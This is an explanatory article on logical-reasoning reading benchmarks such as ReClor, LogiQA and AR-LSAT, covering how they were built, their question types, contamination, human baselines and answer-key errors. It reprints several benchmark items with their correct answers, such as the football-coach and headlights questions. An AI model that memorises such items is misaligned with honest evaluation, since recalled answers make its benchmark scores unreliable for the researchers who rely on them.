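# Logical reasoning benchmarks in multiple-choice reading comprehension: how they are built, how they differ from general question-answering tests, and what high scores show

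## What a logical reading question asks

A logical reading benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions that measures how well a computer program reasons about what it reads. Each item has a short passage, a question and several options. The passage does not state the right option, so the reader has to infer it. In general question-answering tests such as SQuAD and RACE, by contrast, the reader can mostly find the answer in the text or recognise a paraphrase of it. The main logical reading benchmarks are ReClor, LogiQA, LogiQA 2.0 and AR-LSAT. All four draw on examinations that people sit, such as the American law school admission test (LSAT) and the Chinese civil service examination.

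A high score on such a benchmark may be evidence that a model can deduce. The strength of that evidence depends first on what the questions require, which varies from question to question.

### Passages, options and scores

The passage, which some papers call the context or the stimulus, is usually a single paragraph. It averages about 75 words in both ReClor and LogiQA. One option is right, and the rest are distractors, wrong options that the examiners wrote to look plausible.

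A model's accuracy is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. The chance rate, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing, is one divided by the number of options. It is 25% on ReClor and LogiQA, which have four options per question. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists AR-LSAT as having five, so its chance rate is 20%. A guesser's score usually stays close to the chance rate on a long test. With 1,000 four-option questions, it will usually be within three percentage points of 25%.

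Scores in the middle are harder to interpret because models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A model could score 50% on four-option questions by answering a third of them correctly without guessing and guessing on the rest, since 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2. Another could get the same score by ruling out two distractors every time and picking at random between the remaining options.

### The models that take the tests

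Much of the early work used fine-tuned encoders. An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa is a neural network that turns text into numbers and does not write text. Its developers pre-train it on a large body of text, and researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on a benchmark's questions. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Researchers join the passage, the question and one option into a single string for each option, and the network scores every string. The model's answer is the option with the highest score, and it comes with no written steps to inspect.

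A prompted language model needs no training on the benchmark. The researcher gives it the question and an instruction, and it replies with either a letter alone or a worked answer. In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026), Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues describe two common ways to get a worked answer. The researcher can show the model example answers with reasons, or add a sentence inviting it to think step by step. Both are called chain-of-thought prompting.

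Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps, called the thinking trace, before they answer. They do this without being asked because their developers have trained them to by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. They also spend more computation on each answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) classifies OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, and the recent Claude and Gemini models as reasoning models.

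### A question with a forced answer

One LogiQA question concerns a football coach who has six players, U, V, W, X, Y and Z, and four rules for the best arrangement. Exactly one of V and X is on the field. V is off only if U is off. If W is on, then X is on. If Y and Z are both on, then W is on. The test-taker must choose the appropriate arrangement when U and Z are both on the field. The correct option, with V on and Y off, follows from the rules in four steps.

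1. U is on. V can be off only when U is off, so V is on.
2. Exactly one of V and X plays, so X is off.
3. W on the field would require X on the field, so W is off.
4. Y and Z together would require W. Z is on and W is off, so Y is off.

That determines whether each of the six players is playing. The first step is the easiest to get wrong, because a reader who mistakes "only if" for "if" can't infer from U's playing that V is playing too.

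The distractors are good because each is half right: one has X on and Y off, one has V and W both on, and one has V and Y both off. Step 1 eliminates the option with V off, step 2 the option with X on, and step 3 the option with W on. Someone working by elimination can stop there and choose correctly without using the fact that Z is on the field, so even a correct answer reached by reasoning need not reflect the whole deduction.

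### A question about an explanation

*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) opens with a different sort of question, adapted from the LSAT. Where headlights are optional in good visibility, drivers who always use them have fewer collisions than drivers who use them only in poor visibility. Yet laws that make headlights compulsory at all times do not reduce the total number of collisions. The test-taker must choose the option that, if true, would do most to resolve the apparent discrepancy.

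The right option is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law does not require it. If so, the drivers with their lights on have fewer collisions because they are careful. Requiring everyone to use headlights does not make careless drivers careful, so the total number of collisions does not change.

Two distractors have little bearing on the puzzle: that one driver in four uses headlights on clear days, and that a compulsory law is fairly easy to enforce. The third, that daytime visibility is often poor in the places with compulsory laws, is better. A test taker who had chosen it asked on the forum of PowerScore, a test-preparation firm, what was wrong with it. Dave Killoran of PowerScore, paraphrasing the official explanation, replied that it was the most popular wrong answer, and that it can explain why the compulsory laws failed but not why drivers who use headlights by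 choice have a better record.

The passage doesn't make the right option true, since everything in it could still hold if plenty of careless drivers kept their lights on all day. "If true" means that the reader should accept the option and then consider how it would affect the passage, so the option supports the passage, the reverse of the football question. The standard is also looser. According to the directions in LawHub's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions 7*, where the original question appears with a fifth option, more than one choice could conceivably answer a question, and test takers should pick the best.

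### Deduction, induction and abduction

In a deduction, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. The football answer is a deduction because, with U and Z on the field, the four rules require V to be on and Y to be off. Induction and abduction don't provide this guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) defines induction as inference based only on observed frequencies. For example, 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, so we infer that she speaks both. Abduction relies on what would best explain the facts. For example, Tim and Harry ended their friendship in a terrible row, but someone has just seen them jogging together, so they have presumably made up.

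New facts can undermine an abductive conclusion. If Tim and Harry turned out to be former business partners with money matters to settle, their jogging together would no longer be much evidence about their friendship. The headlights answer could be weakened in the same way, because if traffic had doubled in the year a law took effect, a flat collision total would have another explanation. No new fact can undermine the football answer, however, as long as the four rules hold.

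Cotnareanu and colleagues define the distinction formally. Let P be the premises and Q the statement at issue. In a deductive problem, P entails either Q or not-Q. In an abductive problem, P entails neither, and the solver has to find some unstated piece of common sense, C, such that P and C together entail one or the other. The headlights question is roughly a search for C among the answer choices, except that the reader already knows the puzzling facts are true and only has to pick the choice that would explain them.

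Arkoudas and Batzoglou point to philosophers who hold that supposed inductions and abductions are really deductions with unstated premises. One could treat the headlights answer this way by adding that careful drivers have fewer collisions and that daytime headlights do nothing by themselves to prevent them. That seems fair, but someone still has to judge which missing premises are reasonable, and the passage doesn't help with that. The distinction that matters for interpreting a benchmark score is whether the passage settles the answer.

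### Deductive questions and argument questions

The right answer to a deductive question must be true if the passage is true. An argument question is about how good an argument is, such as what would weaken it, what it assumes, or where it goes wrong. The headlights passage strictly speaking contains no argument, only two facts that seem to conflict, but its question still belongs with the argument questions because the reader has to judge how much an option would help reconcile them.

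The makers of these benchmarks use "logical reasoning" to cover both deduction and induction. Yu and colleagues sort ReClor's test questions into 17 types. In one, "implication", the reader finds what follows from the premises, but deductive questions are a minority. Other types ask the reader to strengthen or weaken an argument, name its flaw, find an argument with the same flaw, or say what role a statement plays. This broad usage comes from the examination. *Logical Reasoning*, published by the Law School Admission Council, which sets the LSAT, lists reasoning by analogy, identifying explanations and judging the effect of additional evidence among the skills tested. Inductive arguments often appear as examples to criticise. In one of LawHub's sample questions, the argument is that a newly found painting is probably by Carpaccio because it has sumptuous reds, as most Carpaccios do, and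 the test taker has to find another argument with the same flaw.

The council classes questions like the football one separately, as analytical reasoning, which is the "AR" in AR-LSAT. According to LSAC's *Analytical Reasoning Questions*, they require deducing what could or must be true from a set of facts and rules.

LogiQA is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues describe its questions as deductive and sort them into five types, by whether they depend on categories ("all", "some", "no"), sufficient conditions, necessary conditions, "either–or" or "both–and". Yet one of their examples asks for a missing premise. The stated premise is that nobody who lives in dormitory area A is a textile worker, and the conclusion is that some employees in workshop B do not live in area A. The missing premise is that some textile workers work in workshop B. This is worded as an argument question, but a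 reader checks each option purely by deduction, adding it to the passage and seeing whether the conclusion must then be true. The two classes therefore overlap, and a question's wording does not always indicate the reasoning it needs.

### Natural language inference

Natural language inference is an older and simpler test that has no answer options. The model gets a premise and a hypothesis, usually a sentence each, and labels the pair. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, *contradiction* that it must be false, and *neutral* that the premise does not settle it. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built a large collection of such pairs by showing people the caption of a photograph and having them write one sentence for each label. If the caption describes two dogs running through a field,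 "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, a sentence about puppies running to catch a stick is neutral, and one about pets sitting on a couch is a contradiction. Ordinary readers' judgements determine the labels, a practice that Arkoudas and Batzoglou call "entailment by democracy". They worry that a model could score well by copying common mistakes. Annotation rules can be stricter. Under the rules in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), a plausible detail is neutral if the premise does not state it.

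The three labels also distinguish the two worked examples, if we treat each passage as the premise and each option as a hypothesis. In the football question, the right option is an entailment and all three distractors are contradictions. In the headlights question, all four options are neutral, so labeling them correctly would give no basis for choosing one.

Distractors in a deductive question can be neutral too, and these are often the tempting ones. According to another ReClor passage, reading an alphabetic language requires both awareness of the separate sounds in speech and knowledge of how letters represent them, and many children taught by the "whole-language" method do learn to read. It follows that the method does not prevent some children from learning what letters stand for. One distractor is that the method taught them this, which does not follow because they may have learned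 it elsewhere.

### What deductive ability would look like from outside

Models sometimes reach right answers through bad inferences, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou note, so a correct answer alone does not show how a model reached it. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that deduction would produce but a shortcut would be unlikely to. A shortcut is a feature, such as a telltale word, that predicts the right option without the reasoning the question is meant to test. On deductive questions, researchers can look for five signs, which are better evidence that a model lacks the ability than that it has it. Jiang and Zhai argue in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) that a finite test can show a model failing, but that success is evidence only about the cases tested.

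A model should need the passage to answer the question. Without the coach's rules, there is no logical reason to prefer V on and Y off to any other arrangement, so the accuracy of a model that uses only deduction should fall to about 25%.

The model should also succeed on newly written questions, whose answers it cannot have memorized. If a benchmark's questions or answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination, it may just be recalling that the football answer is B.

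The answer to a logical reading question stays the same if one renames the players, shuffles the rules, or replaces "if W is on, then X is on" with "if X is off, then W is off". Jiang and Zhai therefore count a model as competent on a problem only if it answers every equivalent version correctly, a much stricter standard than high accuracy on each version. In their test, on problems about who stands in front of whom, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on one wording and 72% on the other, but answered both correctly in only about 55% of pairs.

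A model that has deduced the answer should be able to explain why the distractors fail. It should be able to reject "V and W both on" because W requires X to be on, and X is off. It should also be able to classify the whole-language distractor as unsupported rather than false.

Last, the model should be able to set aside what it believes about the world. If all fish can fly and a salmon is a fish, then a salmon can fly, and a reader who rejects that conclusion is relying on outside knowledge. *DivLogicEval* (2025) uses counterintuitive statements for this reason. Common sense may help a model with ReClor and LogiQA, which would make it unclear which ability a better score reflects. This sign applies only to deductive questions. In the headlights question, a reader has to bring in the belief that careful drivers have fewer collisions, because the passage does not supply it.

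## How the benchmarks were built

The four main benchmarks take their questions from examinations. Building them meant deciding which questions to drop, how many answer options to keep, whether to translate, and what human score to compare with a model's. Some of these decisions change scores by several points, while others limit what even a high score can show.

### ReClor

Yu and colleagues gathered 6,138 questions from open websites and books. They used exam questions because few crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) have the skill in logic needed to write them. Of the questions, 91.22% come from actual exams for the LSAT and the GMAT, an admission test for business schools, and the other 540 or so come from practice exams.

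The original exam questions had five options each. To comply with fair use, the part of American copyright law that allows limited copying, Yu and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option per question at random. This raised the expected score from random guessing from 20% to 25%. It also made some questions easier than others, because wrong options are not equally tempting, and the deletion will have removed the most tempting one in about a quarter of the questions. The headlights question kept its most popular wrong answer, about poor daytime visibility, and would have lost most of its difficulty without it. A model's ReClor score is therefore not directly comparable with a candidate's percentage on the real exam.

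Yu and colleagues split the questions into 4,638 for training, 500 for validation (choosing a model's settings) and 1,000 for testing. They labelled only the test questions by type, using descriptions adapted from a catalogue by Khan Academy, a free teaching website. The most common types are identifying a flaw (11.7%), finding a necessary assumption (11.4%), weakening an argument (11.3%) and strengthening one (9.4%). Questions that ask for an explanation, like the headlights one, make up 8.4%.

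Implication, the plainly deductive type, accounts for 4.6% of the test, or 46 questions. Another 3.0% ask for an assumption that would make the argument valid, which a reader can also check by deduction, as in LogiQA's question about the dormitory. A model that failed every implication question could still score 95.4% overall. Scoring the 46 implication questions separately gives only a rough measure, because there are so few of them. A model that gets half of such questions right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 36% to 64% on those 46.

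### LogiQA

Liu and colleagues built LogiQA from 13,918 questions from China's national civil service examination, which they took from the official website. They removed questions that did not have exactly four options, needed a picture or table, or repeated another question word for word. They also removed those containing the words "underlined" or "sort sentences", since plain text doesn't show underlining. That left 8,678 questions, or 62%. These already had four options, so the researchers didn't have to delete any distractors.

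Five professional English speakers then translated the questions from Chinese, and three proofreaders sent back any translation they rejected. Liu and colleagues also released the Chinese originals, so researchers can check the English questions against what the examiners wrote.

The five types come from Patrick Hurley's textbook *A Concise Introduction to Logic*. In the test set, 30.8% of questions involve categories, 27.6% sufficient conditions, 24.7% necessary conditions, 21.3% "both–and" and 18.5% "either–or". The figures total more than 100% because a question can belong to several types.

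These types describe the logical words in a question, whereas ReClor's describe the task. In one LogiQA question, Hank tells Jimmy, "If it doesn't rain tomorrow, then I'll go climbing." The next day it drizzles, so Jimmy assumes Hank will stay home. When he learns that Hank went climbing, he accuses Hank of breaking his word. The correct answer is that Jimmy's reasoning is illogical, since Hank never said what he would do if it rained. Liu and colleagues class the question under sufficient conditions, but in ReClor it would count as identifying a flaw, so it makes little sense to compare a model's results by type across the two benchmarks.

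LogiQA's test set has 867 questions according to Liu and colleagues' paper, but 651 in the files they released. The paper describes a random split, with 80% of the questions for training and 10% each for validation and testing. (Its breakdown of the test set by length adds up to 876, presumably because someone swapped two digits.) The released files contain 7,376 questions for training and 651 each for validation and testing, or about 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. Both versions total 8,678 questions, so they probably contain the same questions, divided differently.

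Later researchers use the released files. *Modeling Hierarchical Reasoning Chains by Linking Discourse Units and Key Phrases* (2023) lists the 651-question test set, as does the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks. So scores from the 2020 paper and more recent scores probably come from different sets of questions. Sampling error alone is over three points on a test of either size, so a gap of two or three points between an old score and a new one means little.

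### LogiQA 2.0

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) revised the benchmark in *Logiqa2.0 dataset*. They added practice questions from various sources and newly released examination questions, which about 20 Chinese provinces produce each year. They also paid Speechocean, a data annotation company, to translate everything again, with instructions to preserve the original logic and give every pronoun one clear referent. The translation took 667 working hours in late 2021 and cost 45,000 yuan. For the first version's 8,678 questions alone, that would be less than five minutes each, which isn't much time to translate a passage, a question and four options.

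Three workers then answered every question. If two or more of them disagreed with the official answer, the translators redid the question. This procedure is good at catching mistranslations, but it relies on the examiners' answer always being right. When that answer is wrong, careful workers will keep disagreeing, and translators can satisfy them only by changing the English to fit the official answer.

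Five workers assigned the types, each judging a single type for all questions. One question is about Aristotle's theory of poetry. According to the passage, medieval Arab poets can't have been interested in the theory, because an interested poet would have wanted to read Homer, and nobody translated Homer into Arabic until modern times. The test-taker has to choose the option that supports this argument. The correct option is that some medieval Arab translators had Homer's poems in Greek, which rules out the possibility that there was nothing to translate. That option doesn't follow from the passage, so this is an argument question, but the workers gave it three of the five deductive labels. Researchers therefore can't isolate the deductive questions by filtering on type.

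LogiQA 2.0 also has a natural language inference version, which Liu and colleagues made by converting the multiple-choice questions into premises and a conclusion, labelled "entailed" or "not entailed". In one item, a software company's employees include three Cantonese, one Beijinger and three northerners. Four people work only on software development and two only on sales. The conclusion is that there are at least 7 people and at most 12, and the label is "not entailed". The reader has to know that Beijing is in the north, so the Beijinger is one of the three northerners. The passage therefore describes six people by origin and six by job. These could be the same six people or twelve different ones, so the minimum is 6.

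The inference version has only two labels, so it cannot distinguish a conclusion that the premises contradict from one that they leave open. ConTRoL, an alternative listed in the 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues, makes this distinction with the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "can't say". It has 8,325 items from recruitment tests for banks and the American police, among others.

Researchers now use both forms of LogiQA 2.0. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026), for example, randomly samples 500 test items from each. Accuracies on the two forms can't be compared directly, because random guessing gets 25% on the multiple-choice form, while the baseline for the inference form depends on how common each label is. If all four options of every question became separate items, a program that always answered "not entailed" could score about 75%.

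### AR-LSAT

*AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) collects analytical reasoning questions, popularly called logic games, from nearly 90 LSATs given between 1991 and 2016. It keeps only the 2,046 questions that had five options. Each passage introduces some people or things and a set of rules, and several questions follow. In ordering games (42.5% of the total), the solver works out a sequence, such as the order in which five students perform at a recital. In grouping games (38.75%), the solver divides people among groups. In assignment games (18.75%), the solver matches each person with a feature, such as the weekday on which a cashier works. LogiQA's football question would count as a grouping game, with the players on the field as one group and those off it as the other.

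In one grouping game, seven directors, A to G, each serve on committee X or committee Y, under five rules.

- If A is on X, then B is on Y.
- If C is on X, then D and E are on Y.
- F and G are on different committees.
- E and A are on different committees.
- If G is on X, then B is on X.

The question is what could be true if D and F are both on committee X. The correct option is that C and E are both on committee Y. C must be on Y, because putting C on X would force D onto Y. E doesn't have to be on Y, but it can be without breaking a rule, as long as A is on X and B and G are on Y. Every wrong option breaks a rule. For example, B and G can't both be on X, because F is on X and F and G must be on different committees.

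The right answer here could be true but doesn't have to be, so the task differs slightly from the football question. It still tests deduction, because the passage rules out the other four options. About 27% of the test questions ask what could be true or false, 26% ask what must be true or false, and 16% ask for an arrangement that satisfies all the rules. The rest include some harder kinds, such as finding a new rule that could replace an old one without changing the result.

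AR-LSAT is the closest of the four benchmarks to a pure test of deduction. Its main weakness is its small size. Zhong and colleagues put 1,585 questions in the training set, 231 in the validation set and 230 in the test set. A guesser will usually score between 15% and 25% on 230 five-option questions, so the 21% to 23% they report for fine-tuned encoders is no evidence of any ability. Two of the ten question types have about three test questions each, too few to support conclusions about those types.

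*From LSAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, reports 2,091 questions on 360 passages, 45 more questions than the earlier paper. The team included questions that had only four options and repeated one wrong option in each to make a fifth. The extra questions are all in the training set, and the validation and test sets are the same size as before, so the two papers' test scores are probably comparable.

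The 230 test questions in AR-LSAT belong to just 40 games. Questions on the same game share a set-up, so a model that misreads one rule may get several of them wrong. This makes scores even less precise than the number of questions suggests.

### The end of the logic games

In August 2024, the LSAT replaced its logic games with a second logical reasoning section. LSAC had settled in 2019 with two blind people who said the games put blind test takers at a disadvantage because they could not draw or use diagrams, according to LSAC's *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT* (2023). Susan Krinsky, an LSAC executive, wrote that not all blind test takers shared the concern, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *‘Logic games’ section of LSAT to be removed beginning August 2024* (2023). LSAC still promised to look for other ways to assess deductive reasoning, and it announced the replacement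 in October 2023.

The complaint was about diagrams, so the change doesn't suggest that the games measured deduction badly, but it did end the supply of official games. Researchers who want to test a model on questions published after its training can still find new LSAT questions like those in ReClor, because LSAC kept the content of the logical reasoning section the same and doubled its share of the score. For logic games, they have to write their own or use old ones.

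Malik (2024), in *Lost in the Logic*, built another set of logic games, with 413 questions from 18 past LSATs. It uses only tests that anyone can read with a free account, because others are behind a paywall and could not be republished. Malik also recorded difficulty ratings from 1 to 5 for each game and question, taken from the test-preparation site 7Sage. AR-LSAT has no difficulty ratings, so a researcher can't readily tell whether a model that scores 40% is solving the easy questions or doing equally well on all of them.

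### What examination questions gain and cost

Professional examiners have strong reasons to make sure exactly one option is right, because people's careers depend on the result. LSAC also tries out new LSAT questions in an unscored section before using them, partly to check for bias. Few research teams could test their questions on thousands of motivated people.

Examinations supply fewer items than crowdworkers can write. Crowdworkers produced the 570,000 sentence pairs in the collection by Bowman and colleagues, nearly a hundred times the number of questions in ReClor. Small training sets matter most for fine-tuned encoders, which have to learn the task from the benchmark's own examples. Wang and colleagues argue that scarce data can be useful because it makes it harder for a program to succeed by learning patterns from many examples. That seems plausible for encoders trained on a few thousand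 questions, but less so for large language models, whose training data may include the examination papers themselves.

Examination questions are also public. Candidates practise on past papers, and publishers sell books that explain the answers. A prompted model may have been trained on many of these questions and explanations before it is tested. Researchers can more easily get questions that are new to a model by having someone write them, but those questions lack the examiners' checks.

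Differences in the number of options are easier to correct for. One can subtract the chance rate from the score and divide by one minus the chance rate. The result is the share of questions a test-taker would have to know to get that score while guessing blindly on the rest. A score of 60% corresponds to 47% on a four-option test and 50% on a five-option one. The correction can't account for ReClor's random deletion of wrong options, though, because it treats all distractors as equally tempting.

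### Splits, hidden answers and licences

ReClor and LogiQA both use a random split between training and test questions, according to *Modeling Hierarchical Reasoning Chains by Linking Discourse Units and Key Phrases*. A random split keeps the test questions similar in kind to the training questions, which makes the comparison between encoders fair. But it also lets an encoder learn the habits of particular examiners, such as how they tend to word a right answer, and benefit from them in the test. A split by exam or by year would show whether what the encoder learned carries over to other exams.

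Some passages may also appear in both the training and test sets. Wang and colleagues count 4,545 logical reasoning questions on 4,335 passages in the LSATs they collected, so about 200 questions reuse another question's passage. Yu and colleagues list 6,138 passages for ReClor's 6,138 questions. If they counted shared passages once per question, a random split could put one question in the training set and another on the same passage in the test set. The same could happen in LogiQA, where Liu and colleagues removed duplicates only if both the passage and the question were the same. It probably can't happen in AR-LSAT, because the passages in its three parts (280, 40 and 40) add up to the total of 360, which suggests that each passage is in only one part.

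Unusually, ReClor's makers don't publish the answers to its test questions. Researchers upload a model's choices to EvalAI, a public website for evaluating programs, and get back a score. This prevents anyone from training a model on test answers from the benchmark's own files. It also makes individual mistakes harder to study, so researchers have to use the 500 validation questions for that. Withholding the answers can't ensure that a large language model hasn't been trained on them, because Yu and colleagues took the questions from websites and books.

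In the first LogiQA release, the right answer to each question is on the line before the passage. The LogiQA 2.0 files also contain the answers. If a developer collects training text from the web without excluding these files, the model may be trained on the questions together with their answers.

The licences differ too. ReClor is available for non-commercial research only. LogiQA 2.0 has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires any adapted version that is shared to carry the same terms. The original LogiQA release had no licence file, so its terms of reuse are unclear. These restrictions affect researchers who want to publish a corrected or reworded version of a benchmark. They do less to prevent contamination, because the same questions are available elsewhere.

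### Human scores

Researchers often compare a model's score on a benchmark with "human performance". The human scores for these benchmarks come from a few students, whom the benchmark builders recruited in quite different ways.

| Benchmark | Who answered | Questions | Average score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 10 graduate students | 100, ten per student | 63% | 51% |
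| LogiQA | 3 postgraduates | 500, all answered by each | 86% | 81% |
| AR-LSAT | 10 undergraduates | nearly 100 | 59.7% | 50% |

The students' ReClor score is based on only 100 answers. Even if the ten students were typical of graduate students, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. Yu and colleagues found that one encoder, RoBERTa, scored 65.1% after training on both RACE and ReClor. This was two points above the students, a difference far too small to show that the model was better.

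The students who took AR-LSAT were studying literature, commerce or law. Zhong and colleagues chose people who had never trained for the LSAT, to avoid what they call training bias. The students' score is therefore a baseline for beginners, whereas many real candidates prepare for months. It is hardly fair to compare their score with that of an encoder trained on 1,585 logic-game questions, though a model prompted without examples is in a position more like the students'.

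Data from actual candidates would make a better baseline. Wang and colleagues describe their system's 56.8% on whole LSAT exams as comparable to the median test taker's score. That figure includes reading comprehension as well as the two kinds of reasoning, so it can't serve as the baseline for either benchmark, but it suggests that about 60% is an ordinary human score on the LSAT.

People did much better on LogiQA than on ReClor. Liu and colleagues infer that LogiQA is not very difficult for humans. They may be right, but the human score comes from only three students, who may have been unusually able. A model that scores 75% would be above the human average on ReClor and well below it on LogiQA, and part of that difference could be due to who took each test.

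Two of the benchmarks also have a "ceiling", a figure meant to represent the best that people could do. For ReClor, Yu and colleagues set it at 100% without testing anyone, reasoning that the questions come from high-quality examinations and are unambiguous. For LogiQA, Liu and colleagues counted a question as solved if at least one of the three postgraduates got it right, which gave a ceiling of 95%. They give it as 96% in their introduction, but in the results that is the figure for the Chinese version, so they probably copied the wrong number.

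LogiQA's method for calculating the human ceiling is lenient because it counts a question as correct if any one of three people answers it correctly. Three people guessing at random on every question would reach a ceiling of 58%, because the chance that all three miss a four-option question is only 0.75³, or 42%. No individual scored 95%, and a group could do so only if it could tell which member to believe.

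If each postgraduate had an independent 14% chance of getting any given question wrong, all three would miss about one question in 360, and the ceiling would be 99.7%. In fact, they all missed the same 25 of the 500 questions, or 5%. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, so those questions must have been either unusually hard or faulty.

### Faulty translations and wrong answers

Those 25 questions give a rough idea of how many faulty questions LogiQA could have, because capable readers will all tend to miss a question if its official answer is wrong or its English is misleading. Some of the 25 are presumably sound but too difficult, which would make the rate of faults lower than 5%. But a reader can match a wrong official answer by luck or by making the examiner's mistake, so the rate could also be higher than 5%.

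Translation seems to account for little of this. People averaged 88% on the Chinese version and 86% on the English one, with ceilings of 96% and 95%. RoBERTa scored 37.33% in Chinese and 35.31% in English, although these were two separate models, each pre-trained on its own language. All the differences are small enough to be chance. But these are averages, and translating a single "only if" as "if" can make a question unanswerable without noticeably changing them.

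One question that Liu and colleagues print as an example of a model's mistakes may itself be faulty. The passage defines children's products as those intended for play or use by children aged 12 or younger. The official answer is comic books suitable for children of around ten. But another option is milk powder for infants up to the age of one, which in ordinary English is surely also a product for use by children, though the Chinese word may be narrower. RoBERTa chose a third option, bumper cars, so the possible fault did not affect its score, but a model that chose milk powder would be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

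Systematic checks of related datasets have found higher rates of error. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) audited two collections that pair English sentences with formulas in symbolic logic. Two annotators each reviewed half of the items and then checked the other's half. They found formal errors, such as mismatched brackets or mistyped symbols, in 10.5% of FOLIO's expert-written items and 3% of those in MALLS. They also found well-formed formulas that did not match the meaning of the sentence. These rates don't carry over to LogiQA or ReClor, where the official answer is one letter and an examining body has already used most of the questions. They do show that expert authorship doesn't guarantee a correct answer key.

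Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, a model that reasoned perfectly would score about 95%, and one that scored 98% would have to be giving some of those wrong answers. The same errors would have made almost no difference to the encoders' scores of 35% in 2020.

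## How they differ from general question-answering tests

Yu and colleagues built ReClor, and Liu and colleagues built LogiQA, because they thought earlier reading tests required little logical reasoning. The measurements mostly support this view. But five well-known general tests (SQuAD, RACE, HotpotQA, DROP and COSMOS QA) differ a good deal from one another, and some share features with the logical benchmarks.

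### Where the answer lies

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the simplest case. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted each answer in the text. One paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". There are no answer options, so a program has to pick out the right stretch of text.

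HotpotQA spreads the facts needed to answer a question over two Wikipedia paragraphs. One example in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) asks for the former band of a member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of the album "Apple". One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other lists Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun. This is a deduction, because the two paragraphs together guarantee the answer, but most of the difficulty is in finding the facts. Once the reader has them, there are no conditions to combine or cases to rule out.

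In *DROP*, the answer is often not in the text. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic, and about two-thirds of the answers are numbers. One question is about a painting that sold for $16.3 million when its high estimate was $12 million, and the reader has to calculate the $4.3 million difference.

COSMOS QA uses short extracts from personal blogs and has four options per question. In one extract, the writer finds it humbling to need someone else's help every morning with dressing, shoelaces and hair. The question asks for a possible reason, and the right option is that the writer has a physical disability. Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) report in *Cosmos QA* that more than 83% of the right answers are not stated in the passage. Many of the questions, like the headlights question, call for abduction.

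A test can have answers that the passage doesn't state without being a test of logical reasoning. How the reader gets from the passage to the answer matters more. DROP mostly requires arithmetic and COSMOS QA mostly requires a sensible guess about everyday life, while ReClor and LogiQA require the reader to apply rules or judge an argument.

### How much reasoning the general tests need

Yu and colleagues cite an analysis that found logical reasoning in only 1.2% of sampled SQuAD questions and in none of those from MCTest, an older multiple-choice test about children's stories. The analysts counted induction, deduction, conditional statements and quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"). They must have applied these categories narrowly, since even the Malfunkshun question would count under a broad definition of deduction. Even so, questions like the football one appear to be very rare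 in these tests.

RACE is harder to classify. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) collected its nearly 100,000 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. They paid crowdworkers to answer 500 of the questions and label the reasoning each one needed, and took their SQuAD figures from an earlier study.

| What the question needs | RACE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 15.8% | 39.8% |
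| Recognising a paraphrase | 19.2% | 34.3% |
| Inference from one sentence | 33.4% | 8.6% |
| Inference from several sentences | 25.8% | 11.9% |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable | 5.8% | 5.4% |

Yu and colleagues report that around 70% of RACE questions need only word matching, a paraphrase or a single sentence. Lai and colleagues report that 59.2% need reasoning, counting inferences from one sentence as well as from several. Both figures are correct, and they overlap because both include the third of RACE questions that need an inference from one sentence. Matching and paraphrase alone account for 74% of SQuAD questions but only 35% of RACE questions, so "finding the answer in the text" describes most of SQuAD but only part of RACE.

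The labels also depend heavily on who assigns them. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) turned questions and their answers into statements, then examined 100 statements per test to see what a reader would need to judge each one against the passage. They found that 85 of the RACE statements needed several sentences of the passage, while Lai and colleagues had put the share at 25.8%. One likely reason is that Demszky and colleagues also made statements from wrong options, and rejecting a wrong option can mean checking the whole passage. For SQuAD they counted 27, while Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported 13.6% after labelling 192 questions themselves. Lai and colleagues and Demszky and colleagues both found that RACE needs more inference than SQuAD, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

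### What the reader has to know

COSMOS QA depends most on outside knowledge. Huang and colleagues sorted 500 of its questions by hand and judged that 93.8% needed common sense. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 9.1% of SQuAD questions needed world knowledge to connect the question with the answer, such as knowing that the European Parliament is a governing body. RACE again falls in between, perhaps nearer to COSMOS QA. Demszky and colleagues judged that 48 of their 100 RACE statements needed reasoning about people's attitudes or states of mind, compared with one for SQuAD.

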